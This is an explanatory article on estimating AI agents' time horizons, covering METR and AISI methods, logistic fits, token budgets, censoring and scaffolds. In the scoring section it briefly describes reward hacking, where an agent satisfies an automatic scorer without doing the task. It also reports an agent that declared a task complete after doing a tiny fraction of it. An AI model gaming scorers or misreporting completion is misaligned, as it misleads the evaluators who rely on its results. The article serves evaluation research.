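# How token budgets, attempts and scaffolds change the measured time horizons of AI agents

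## How a time horizon is estimated, and what the evaluator must fix first

The time horizon of an AI agent measures its ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. Its 80% horizon, which is always shorter, is the task length at which it succeeds four times in five. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, prompts and memory and runs its loop of actions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure for METR, an American research nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has since applied it to cybersecurity.

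METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its measurements, explains that the horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can work on its own, as readers often assume. An agent usually finishes a task within its reach several times faster than a person would. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do one each. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes the next fault.

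### Tasks and their human times

METR's original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take humans between one minute and 30 hours. Seven were eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. The other 66 were single steps that take one to 30 seconds, short enough to measure models from before 2023. In one three-second task, the agent must pick out which of four file names is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, it must write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from example files. In an eight-hour task, it must speed up a program that tests trading strategies thirtyfold.

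METR measured human times by having software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists attempt the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task's human time is one hour, whereas the ordinary average would be 75 minutes. For 21 tasks, there was no usable time from a human attempt, so researchers estimated one.

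This calculation leaves out failed attempts, although only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. METR excludes the failures on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But when someone gives up after six hours, that is still some evidence that the task is long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the failures included, and the horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

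The choice of people to time on the tasks matters even more. On a small set of METR's own programming issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A two-hour task in METR's suite is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer two hours.

In January 2026 METR moved to version 1.1 of the suite, with 228 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of these have a measured human time; the rest rely on estimates. AISI's suite is narrower, with cybersecurity tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or exploiting it. AISI tests attacks on whole networks separately. Because the two suites cover different work, a three-hour horizon on one is not equivalent to a three-hour horizon on the other.

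### From runs to a curve

The agent then attempts each task several times, with no memory of its other attempts. Kwa and colleagues made eight attempts, or runs, per task, and METR now makes six. Every run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the threshold for success at human level. For RE-Bench, this is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. An agent that passes five runs out of eight on the 56-minute task has a success rate of 62.5% at 56 minutes. Each task in the suite gives one such point, and success rates tend to fall as tasks get longer. METR gives less weight to tasks from large groups of similar ones, so that sixteen variants of one problem count as four.

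Through this cloud METR fits a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t the human time of the task, and h and β are the two numbers that the fit has to find. When t equals h the fraction is 1/2, whatever β is, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)); the logarithms mean that going from one hour to two costs the agent as much, on the scale inside σ, as going from four hours to eight. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours the curve gives:

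| Human time of task | Success if β = 1 | Success if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 25% |

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be far from it. For example, METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it passed every run on roughly a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

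The 80% horizon follows from the same curve. Setting p to 0.8 makes (t/h)^β equal to 1/4, so t = h·4^(−1/β). With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a flatter curve (smaller β) makes it shorter. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β between about 0.77 and 1. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports METR's figures of two hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5 and a β of about 0.81.

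The two horizons are not independent measurements, because the fitted curve has only two parameters and cannot change at one end without moving at the other. If an agent improves only on very long tasks, the curve gets flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the agent has not got worse at anything. One of the 2025 paper's main authors acknowledges this in a later METR note on the method's limits, and adds that the suite has too few tasks to support a more flexible curve. The same formula also gives a 99% horizon, about half a minute for GPT-5, but this figure is too unreliable to use. According to the note, measuring it would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of human time, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

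### The doubling time

To estimate the trend, METR takes the models that led the field when they came out, plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line. With base-2 logarithms, the slope b is the number of doublings per year, and 1/b is the doubling time in years. For example, if the line rises from one hour to four hours in twelve months, the horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is six months. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR and AISI have since published shorter doubling times for recent years.

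A choice that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor shifts this line up or down without changing its slope. If the factor grows from one release to the next, the slope changes, and so does the doubling time. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, for example, an error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Errors in the human times could still affect the slope. If the people who attempted the harder tasks were also the stronger ones, the error would grow with task length, and ErnestScribbler had no data to test for that. The METR note raises a similar concern about the long tasks without measured times, where a consistent misjudgement could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

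### How far the published horizons reach

The horizon estimate for a single model is imprecise even in the middle of the range. METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at four hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from one hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR computes these intervals by randomly resampling the tasks and runs thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. Version 1.1 raised the estimate for the same model to five hours 20 minutes. Its added long tasks narrowed the interval, which now runs from just under three hours to just over twelve.

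On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. When an agent passes nearly every task, there are few failures to fit the curve to, so the point where it crosses 50% depends on a handful of tasks or lies beyond all of them. Using the 80% horizon instead helps less than one might hope, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam reads four hours for Mythos Preview off METR's 80% chart. That appears to be well within the suite's range, but with β = 1 it corresponds to a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours.

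METR has published new results since that notice, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). The update adds tasks that have far longer estimated human times and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the headline result that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That would be about 40 hours, well past the earlier 16-hour limit. But the claim is a press paraphrase at two removes and doesn't specify a success rate, so it supports little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. The 16-hour limit still applies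 to every horizon that METR measured with version 1.1.

### What people do with the number

Forecasters extrapolate the trend in time horizons. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate is that the horizon will reach one month of human work, which they count as 167 hours, in mid-2029. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also bases its model of AI timelines on horizons. According to the METR note, changing that model's assumption about how fast the doublings speed up can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a forum post, describes a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026. About a month after that forecast, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, and the forecaster concluded that the forecast had been too low.

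If the evaluator's settings halve every measured horizon, the forecast date slips by one doubling time, which is seven months if horizons double every seven months. Errors of this size matter more when a measurement triggers an obligation. Kwa and colleagues point out that many AI developers have committed to letting measured capabilities determine which safeguards they apply. A test that underestimates a model's capabilities can therefore place it below the threshold for those safeguards.

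Naam has a different and broader objection. He thinks the tasks are too clean and that the horizons carry over poorly to work inside AI companies. At 80% success, he finds horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment of his own, and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 account of its own coding agents, reports that they succeeded on 46% of research tasks estimated at two to four hours and 35% of those estimated at four to eight. A logistic curve through those two figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours, whereas METR reports a work week. Part of the gap must come from how human time is measured, since insiders who know the code work several times faster than METR's newcomers. But the discrepancy Naam finds for OpenAI is 33-fold, and familiarity with the code probably doesn't explain all of it. He also compares company data with horizons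 extrapolated from other scores, which adds error. His argument counts against reading a horizon as a forecast of office work, but it doesn't address whether METR's number is a sound measurement of METR's tasks.

### The settings outside the formula

The answer to that question depends on factors that are not in p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). METR's charts label each point with a model's name, but h describes the model in one particular setup, which the evaluator has to choose before the first run.

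METR chooses the scaffold first. It tries a new model on a small development set of tasks, picks either a general-purpose scaffold or a product such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and makes changes where the model fails for spurious reasons. It then starts the runs used to estimate the time horizon, on a separate and larger set of tasks.

The evaluator also needs a scoring rule that sets the pass mark and covers reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task as intended. METR searches its runs for reward hacking by machine and by hand, and human reviewers decide which results to change. In other work, METR found that success drops substantially when people grade the whole product instead of relying on an automatic check.

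The evaluator must also fix the number of attempts. METR averages its six runs per task, so p is the chance that a single run succeeds. Crediting the agent with its best run out of six would give a higher curve from the same data. Within one run, the evaluator can accept one submission (an answer handed in for scoring) or several, and can choose whether to tell the agent if each was right.

Last, the evaluator sets a token budget, the most tokens an agent may use in one run, counting what it reads, what it writes and its intermediate reasoning. Tokens are the pieces of text, each about the size of a short word, that language models read and write. METR sets a token limit and a time limit, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. The evaluator must judge how many are enough, and that choice directly affects the shape of the curve, because agents tend to need the most tokens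 on long tasks and so reach the limit on those first.

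## How a token budget lowers the estimate

An agent works in a loop. The scaffold calls the model, carries out the action the model chose, adds the result to the record of the run, and calls the model again with the whole record. Later calls use more tokens because the record keeps growing. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model has read about 5 million tokens in total after 100 steps and about 20 million after 200. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), which measured eight models on coding tasks, found that input tokens drive the cost of running agents. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, estimated how many tokens a run uses before it reaches a turn limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, the estimate was about 470,000 tokens for a limit of 50 turns and about 16 million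 for a limit of 250, or about 34 times as many tokens for five times as many turns.

A task that takes a person longer usually takes an agent more steps. If every task has the same budget, the agent finishes the short ones with tokens to spare and runs out on some of the long ones, perhaps while it is still making progress. The evaluator scores a run that ran out as a failure, the same as a wrong answer. Success rates therefore drop on long tasks and barely change on short ones. The fitted logistic curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length, so h is smaller for the same model. How much h falls depends on how fast the number of tokens required rises with human time.

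### Tokens against human time

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported an estimate of this relation from 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. For each task, AISI took the cheapest successful run by any agent and plotted its tokens against the task's human time. The software runs came from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the cyber runs from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. On both suites the points roughly follow a power law:

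N = c · t^k

In the formula N = c·t^k, N is the number of tokens, t is the human time in hours, c is the number of tokens a one-hour task needs, and k is an exponent that AISI puts at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task twice as long needs twice as many tokens if k = 1, and about 1.6 times as many if k = 0.7. To separate necessary work from waste, AISI looked at the successful runs that used the fewest tokens. If even these runs use more tokens on longer tasks, inefficient agents can't be the whole explanation for the increase.

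*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates two reasons why agents have become more expensive to run. They may be completing larger tasks, or they may be using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. If token use scales with task length with an exponent of 1 or less, that fits the first reason, because tokens per hour of human work then stay level or fall as tasks get longer.

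AISI also says, in round numbers, that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on week-long work. These figures are hard to reconcile with the stated exponent. The table shows what the power law gives if a one-hour task takes 1 million tokens.

| Human time | k = 0.7 | k = 1 | AISI's round numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 57,000 | 17,000 | thousands |
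| 1 hour | 1 million | 1 million | millions |
| 40 hours | 13 million | 40 million | billions |

If tokens rise a thousandfold as human time rises 60-fold, from a minute to an hour, the exponent k is about 1.7. If they rise that much from an hour to a 40-hour week, it is about 1.9. On a generous reading, k = 1 is possible if an hour-long task takes 25 million tokens and a minute-long task takes about 400,000, but no such reading works for k = 0.7. Even 25 million tokens per hour looks too high compared with AISI's own example. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and models began to complete it with budgets of 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour.

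The billions may come from MirrorCode, a benchmark by the research institute Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens on a MirrorCode task that would take an engineer weeks. This is only one model on one kind of task, and it may have used far more tokens than the task required. For testing week-long tasks, the exponent would give a budget of tens of millions of tokens, while the round numbers would give one about a hundred times larger.

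The exponent is also unreliable, because AISI's plot includes only successful runs. If one week-long task needs 30 million tokens and another needs 200 million, agents limited to 50 million can complete only the first, so only that task appears in the plot. Long tasks then seem to need fewer tokens than they do, and the fitted exponent is too low. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026), which predicts how much time or how many tokens an agent will need, treats stopped runs as censored data. A run stopped at 50 million tokens shows only that the attempt needed more than 50 million. Including stopped runs in the fit this way would remove part of the bias.

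Taking the minimum over many agents has the opposite effect and raises the exponent. Nearly every agent solves the short tasks, so their minimum comes from many successes, while the longest tasks may have only one or two. Suppose the token counts of successful runs on a task are log-normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm. The lowest of 20 counts is then typically about 15% of the median, whereas a single count is typically at the median. If all 20 agents solve the one-minute tasks and only one solves the ten-hour tasks, this difference adds about 0.3 to the exponent. Models from 2023 may raise it further. They did not write long chains of reasoning before acting, so they could have the lowest token counts on short tasks and no successes on long ones.

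*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that runs of the same problem differ most when the problem is costly. If they also differ more in proportion to the cost, the minimum on those problems falls further below a typical run, which would lower the exponent again. The net direction of these errors is unclear.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, to test whether the tokens a model generates per correct answer rise faster than the time of the fastest human solvers. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 they rose more slowly, with an exponent of 0.64, just below AISI's range. The fitted line accounted for a little over half of the variation. But the fit left out every problem that the model solved less than half the time, and the paper acknowledges that this ignores problems that are too hard for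 the model. It also counted only the tokens the model wrote, whereas AISI's totals include what the model read. Five of the paper's fits had exponents above 1, all for agentic set-ups, the case closest to AISI's, but four of them were too imprecise to support much of a conclusion.

AISI describes its power law as forthcoming work. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, addresses a closely related question and may report part of that work, but its abstract is about how token needs vary within single tasks and gives no exponent for human time. For now, the exponent is a rough guide. Token needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a task takes a human, and the evidence is most limited for the longest tasks, where a token budget matters most.

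### An invented example

To see what this does to a horizon, take an imaginary agent whose 50% horizon without any budget is four hours, with β = 1. Its 80% horizon is then one hour. Let its median token need be 1 million per human hour, again with a log-normal spread of 1, so that about two-thirds of runs need between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median. A run succeeds if the agent is able to do the task and also has enough tokens, and for simplicity the two are independent. With a budget of B million tokens, the chance of success on a task of t hours is:

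p(t) = 1/(1 + t/4) × Φ(ln(B/t))

The first factor is the uncapped success curve. The second is the chance that the budget B is enough, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) uses the same product for language models with a limit on answer length. It multiplies the accuracy a model would reach without the limit by the fraction of that accuracy the model reaches within it.

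| Human time | Success without a cap | Chance that 2.5M tokens are enough | Success with 2.5M | Success with 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 89% | 95% | 84% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 82% | 66% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 59% | 39% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 32% | 16% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 12% | 4% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 3% | 1% | 17% |

With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, success falls to 80% at a task length of about 0.6 hours instead of one, and to 50% at about 1.5 hours instead of four. With 50 million, these lengths barely change, at one hour and three hours 57 minutes. An evaluator would estimate them by fitting a logistic curve to the success rates, rather than reading them off this exact curve. For the 2.5 million budget, a fit to the seven tasks in the table gives about 0.6 hours for 80% and 1.4 hours for 50%.

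In this example, the cap shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of 2.6 but the 80% horizon by only 1.6, because tasks near the 80% horizon are shorter and mostly fit in the budget. The gap between the two horizons therefore shrinks from a factor of 4 to 2.5. A gap that small in real measurements would be a reason to check for truncation. The gaps in METR's 2025 paper are factors of four to six, which show no sign of severe truncation. This is weak evidence, however, since nobody knows how steep those curves would have been with unlimited tokens.

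Even an agent that could solve any task with enough tokens would have a measured 50% horizon of 2.5 hours under the smaller budget, because half of its runs on tasks of that length would need more than 2.5 million tokens. It could raise its horizon under this budget only by using fewer tokens per task.

The result depends on assuming independence. Tasks that use many tokens are often hard in other ways too, so the agent might have failed many of them anyway. In the extreme case, the runs that would need the most tokens are exactly those most likely to fail even with unlimited tokens. The 2.5 million token budget then moves the 50% crossing only to 2.5 hours and leaves the 80% crossing at one hour. A real agent probably falls between this case and independence, so its capped 50% horizon would be between 1.5 and 2.5 hours.

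### Reading many budgets off one run

Rerunning every task at every budget would be very expensive, so evaluators instead give each agent one large budget and record when it succeeds. In McFadyen and colleagues' calculation, s_i is the final credited score of run i (1 if any submission was correct, 0 otherwise), and κ_i is the number of tokens used when the run first reached that score. The run contributes 0 to the success curve at budgets below κ_i and s_i at budgets of κ_i or more. The curve is the average of these contributions over all runs.

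Suppose five runs each have a limit of 10 million tokens. Four succeed, after 0.4, 1.2, 3 and 9 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The success curve rises to 20% at 0.4 million tokens, 40% at 1.2 million, 60% at 3 million and 80% at 9 million. At 2.5 million tokens, it is still at 40%.

Token censoring uses one set of long runs to estimate time horizons at smaller token budgets. The evaluator picks a token count, marks every run that hadn't succeeded by that point as a failure, and fits the logistic curve to the resulting success rates. AISI uses this method to compare cyber horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, and METR draws similar graphs to check its budgets. The method also works for time limits. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write tools that find faults in code, applies cut-offs of 10 to 50 minutes to finished runs.

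The evaluator counts a token-censored run as a failure at its token budget, rather than treating it as censored data in the statistical sense. This is correct for measuring how often the agent succeeds within 2.5 million tokens, but it would be wrong for estimating how many tokens the task needs.

A success curve built like this can't fall, because a run that has once been right keeps its credit even if the agent later replaces the right answer with a wrong one. The curve therefore doesn't show any harm of this kind from longer runs. McFadyen and colleagues checked what happens when only the first or the last submission counts, in runs where the agent received no feedback on its answers. Success rates were lower on most benchmarks, and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it.

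In many evaluations, the success rate on a whole suite rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. AISI found in its earlier work on cyber tasks that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. The power law helps to explain this. If the tasks in a suite need very different numbers of tokens, each doubling brings a few more of them within reach. Jorgensen and colleagues found that single tasks behave differently, because the number of tokens that successful runs need on any one task varies little on a logarithmic scale. The success rate on a single task therefore stays near zero, rises over a fairly short range of budgets, and levels off. Far below that range, an agent has almost no chance of success however often it tries. The smooth line for the suite combines many such curves, and its slope depends on which tasks the evaluator included.

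### Testing for a plateau

If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is a lower bound. Readers often can't tell whether a published score is a lower bound for this reason. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report results on the benchmarks they studied, and 42 gave no token limit.

Their own test measures the slope of the success curve over the last doubling before the cap:

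g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2)

y is the success rate in percent. Dividing by log10(2) (about 0.30) converts the gain from one doubling of tokens into g, the gain per tenfold increase. If success rises from 60% at 25 million tokens to 62% at 50 million, g is 6.6 percentage points. A curve counts as having plateaued when g is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

With the number of runs in this study, a single success can move a curve across that threshold. The cyber suite has 71 tasks with five runs each, or 355 runs for each model. One success in the last doubling gives g = 0.9, which counts as flat, and two give g = 1.9, which counts as still rising. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, contributed only 12 tasks, so a single late success among 60 runs gives g = 5.5. McFadyen and colleagues call the threshold a descriptive convention, and AISI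 said the plateaus in its earlier cyber curves could shift with larger samples. The test is useful for clearly steep or clearly flat curves, but the label means little near the threshold.

Average success can also stay nearly flat while success on the long tasks rises. If doubling the budget raised success on the 31 longest of METR's 228 tasks by two percentage points and changed nothing else, the average over the suite would rise by only 0.27 points. The test would indicate a plateau, although success on the longest tasks was rising by 6.6 points per tenfold increase in budget. For time horizons, it would be better to apply the test to the long tasks separately, or to compute the horizon at the full budget and at half of it.

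A plateau at 50 million tokens also doesn't rule out further gains at 500 million. If every remaining task needs at least 200 million tokens, the curve stays flat until then. Jorgensen and colleagues used a statistical model of how performance on single tasks changes with tokens to distinguish successive generations of models. They needed only 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, or at most 20 million tokens in all, while the full evaluation had five runs of 50 million tokens on each of 107 tasks, or up to 27 billion. But they also found it hard to predict which new tasks new models would be able to solve, so short runs can show that one model is better than another but not where its curve will end.

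### A shortened run and a small budget

Token censoring assumes that an agent would have done the same things up to 2.5 million tokens whether its budget was 2.5 million or 50 million. That is unlikely if it knows its budget. A sensible agent with 50 million tokens might spend the first three million reading the code and writing tests, but with only 2.5 million it should start on a quick solution straight away. Censoring the longer run at 2.5 million tokens counts it as a failure, although the same agent might have finished in time had it known about the smaller budget.

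In a July 2026 note on measures of capability, METR explains that scores along one run are comparable to scores from separate runs with different budgets only if the agent's behaviour depends on what has already happened in the run and not on what it expects to happen later. METR recommends telling agents and human participants their budget and how their work will be scored, but says the size of the effect is unclear.

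The censored figure is probably too low at small budgets, but it is right at the full budget because nothing has been cut. If so, the difference between the two figures overstates the benefit of a larger budget, and AISI's comparisons between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens could have this error. *CheckerBench* states that it did not rerun its agents with shorter deadlines. Rerunning a sample of tasks under a real small budget would show how large the error is.

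An agent that knows its budget may also submit whatever it has when its tokens are about to run out. If many agents do this and some of their unfinished solutions pass, success jumps just before the limit. Such a jump suggests that the agents stopped because of the limit and might have used more tokens well. In its February 2026 tests of Claude Code and Codex, METR added messages telling the agent how many tokens it had left, and looked for this jump in the success curve. For one of the four combinations of model and scaffold, METR saw no clear plateau in the curve. It repeated that measurement with four times the budget, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

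Other agents fail to account for a budget even when they know it. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents a stated budget of 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into programs that take little compute to run and could do a task without them. Many used up the budget before they had finished, and the scaffold stopped them. When these cases were rerun with the budget still stated but no longer enforced, the average score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on one task rose from 0.71 to 0.93, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But most of the 60 runs still scored below what the underlying model achieved by doing the task directly. The paper concludes that poor tracking of the budget explains some of the weak results but not others.

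In the original experiment, 39 of the 60 agents stopped voluntarily. One concluded that its task had 49 items when it had millions, so it submitted 49 answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unused. A larger budget does not prevent this kind of failure. Evaluators can learn a lot by counting how many failed runs reached the limit and how many ended earlier.

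### Flat curves with other causes

The success curve will be flat near the cap when few runs reach it, but another rule of the evaluation may be stopping them early. HealthBench has one of the flattest curves in McFadyen and colleagues' study. Raising the budget from a typical 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points. But when models received no feedback on their answers, a rule against repetition ended every run after at least three equivalent submissions in a row, and none came near 10 million tokens. The models may well have had nothing better to offer, but the experiment can't show what they would have achieved if they had kept working for 10 million tokens.

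Like token budgets, turn limits and timeouts cut runs short, and they stop the longest tasks first. Going by the estimate for SWE-Bench Pro, a limit of 50 turns would stop runs at about half a million tokens, even if the token budget were 30 million. The success curve would flatten there, and the budget would look generous because most of it was unused.

Sometimes a study has little or no data on performance at larger budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) computed how much security agents gained from larger budgets by replaying finished runs, and found almost no gain for DeepSeek v4 Pro on the Cybench suite. The paper warns against concluding that the model can't make use of more tokens, because the original runs had a low limit and left little to replay at higher budgets.

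Poor memory handling is harder to detect, because the agent keeps working and spending tokens. A long run eventually produces more text than the model can read at once, so the scaffold has to compact the record into a summary. If the summary leaves out something important, the agent may repeat work or lose track of its plan. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared long runs with independent samples that used the same number of tokens. After the first few compactions, the long runs improved no faster than independent sampling, and often more slowly. Human experts competing in the same kind of programming contest gained more and more from additional effort. Such a plateau depends on both the model and its scaffold, and better memory handling could raise it without changing the model or the budget.

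## Larger token budgets on software tasks

In its late 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concluded that the models it had tested were unlikely to benefit from larger token budgets. It estimated the model's 50% horizon at two hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to five hours 50 minutes. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per run, then used token censoring to estimate the horizon at smaller budgets. The model generally used its tokens productively, but the gains beyond 5 million were modest.

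METR's reports give these limits for individual models:

| Model | Scaffold | Tokens per run | What METR found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Triframe and Codex | 16 million | No concern about the budget |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR's default scaffold | 32 million | Modest gains beyond 5 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct and Claude Code | 8 million | No clear plateau in Claude Code |
| Claude Opus 4.5, rerun | Claude Code | 32 million | Horizon barely changed |

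The budgets are not directly comparable because the number of tokens used per action varies. METR accessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through an interface that couldn't return several outputs per request, so the scaffold used more tokens for each action, and METR raised the token limit to its highest yet to compensate. Triframe has several copies of the model propose and rate actions before it carries one out, while ReAct takes one action after another. A run with 16 million tokens in Triframe may therefore contain no more actions than a run with 8 million in ReAct.

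For some models, METR's censored curve jumps at the very end. METR attributes this to the scaffold, which reminds the model to submit when its tokens are nearly gone. Some runs were evidently still going at that point. Those that passed after the reminder count as successes, but others may have submitted unfinished work and failed. The curve can't show how many of those would have succeeded with more tokens.

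A curve can also flatten because current agents can't solve any of the remaining tasks in the suite. METR tested for this by calculating the horizon of a hypothetical agent that does as well on each task as the best real agent did. The result was about ten hours. That is an overestimate, because choosing the best agent for each task after the fact rewards luck, but it is far above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's two hours 42 minutes. So agents could probably have solved some of the remaining tasks, but 32 million tokens were not enough for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to do so. Faulty tasks also lower the measured horizon, and a larger budget won't make them solvable. When METR removed seven that it had identified, the horizon rose by 28%, to three hours 28 minutes.

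This evidence comes from the original suite, which had few of the long tasks that a token limit affects most. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that moving to the newer suite raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55%.

### Four times the budget for Opus 4.5

METR returned to the question in February 2026, on the newer suite, while comparing Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds. It had given each model the same token budget in both scaffolds, and was concerned that Claude Code and Codex might use tokens faster. The censored curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had no clear plateau at 8 million tokens, which seemed to confirm this. When METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, the preliminary horizon barely changed.

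The rerun is better evidence than a censored curve because the agent had the larger budget. It also shows how a censored curve can mislead. Claude Code knew its budget, so it may have spread its work over all 8 million tokens. Many successes would then come late, and the curve would still be rising near the limit. With 32 million tokens, the agent might work for longer and succeed no more often. METR didn't test this explanation, but it fits both results.

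The rerun also limits how much the 8-million-token budget could have lowered Opus 4.5's measured horizon. Suppose the model needed a median of 1 million tokens per human hour, with the same spread as the invented agent in the earlier example, and its token needs didn't depend on whether it could do the task. If its horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes with 8 million tokens, it should have been about 11.5 hours with 32 million. METR saw no increase close to that size, so either Opus 4.5 needed far fewer tokens per human hour, or most of the runs that reached the limit would have failed even with more tokens.

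But METR gives no figure for the second horizon, and "barely changed" could mean a difference of 10 or 20%. METR also reran only one model in one scaffold. For the software tasks in METR's suite and the models of late 2025, the evidence still favours METR's conclusion, and a larger token budget looks unlikely to change the horizon by as much as a factor of two.

### SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench

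In AISI's June 2026 study, McFadyen and colleagues examined a similar question with more models. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Two of their benchmarks concern software. In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent changes an existing code base, and the changed code must pass a set of tests. In TerminalBench, an agent carries out tasks on the command line.

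Each model attempted each of 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and 86 TerminalBench tasks ten times. In five of the ten runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer it submitted was correct. All runs used the same simple ReAct-style scaffold, which allowed repeated submissions and compacted the record of the run when it passed 130,000 tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues compared success at their token caps with success at the budgets typical of published evaluations. Both benchmarks usually limit turns or time, so the typical token budgets are estimates. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

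| Benchmark | Typical budget | Cap | Gain from top of typical range to cap | Gain per tenfold increase over that stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | About 1 point |
| TerminalBench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | About 9 points |

The TerminalBench gain came from raising the budget by only a little more than a third. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 percentage points. By the study's plateau test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens.

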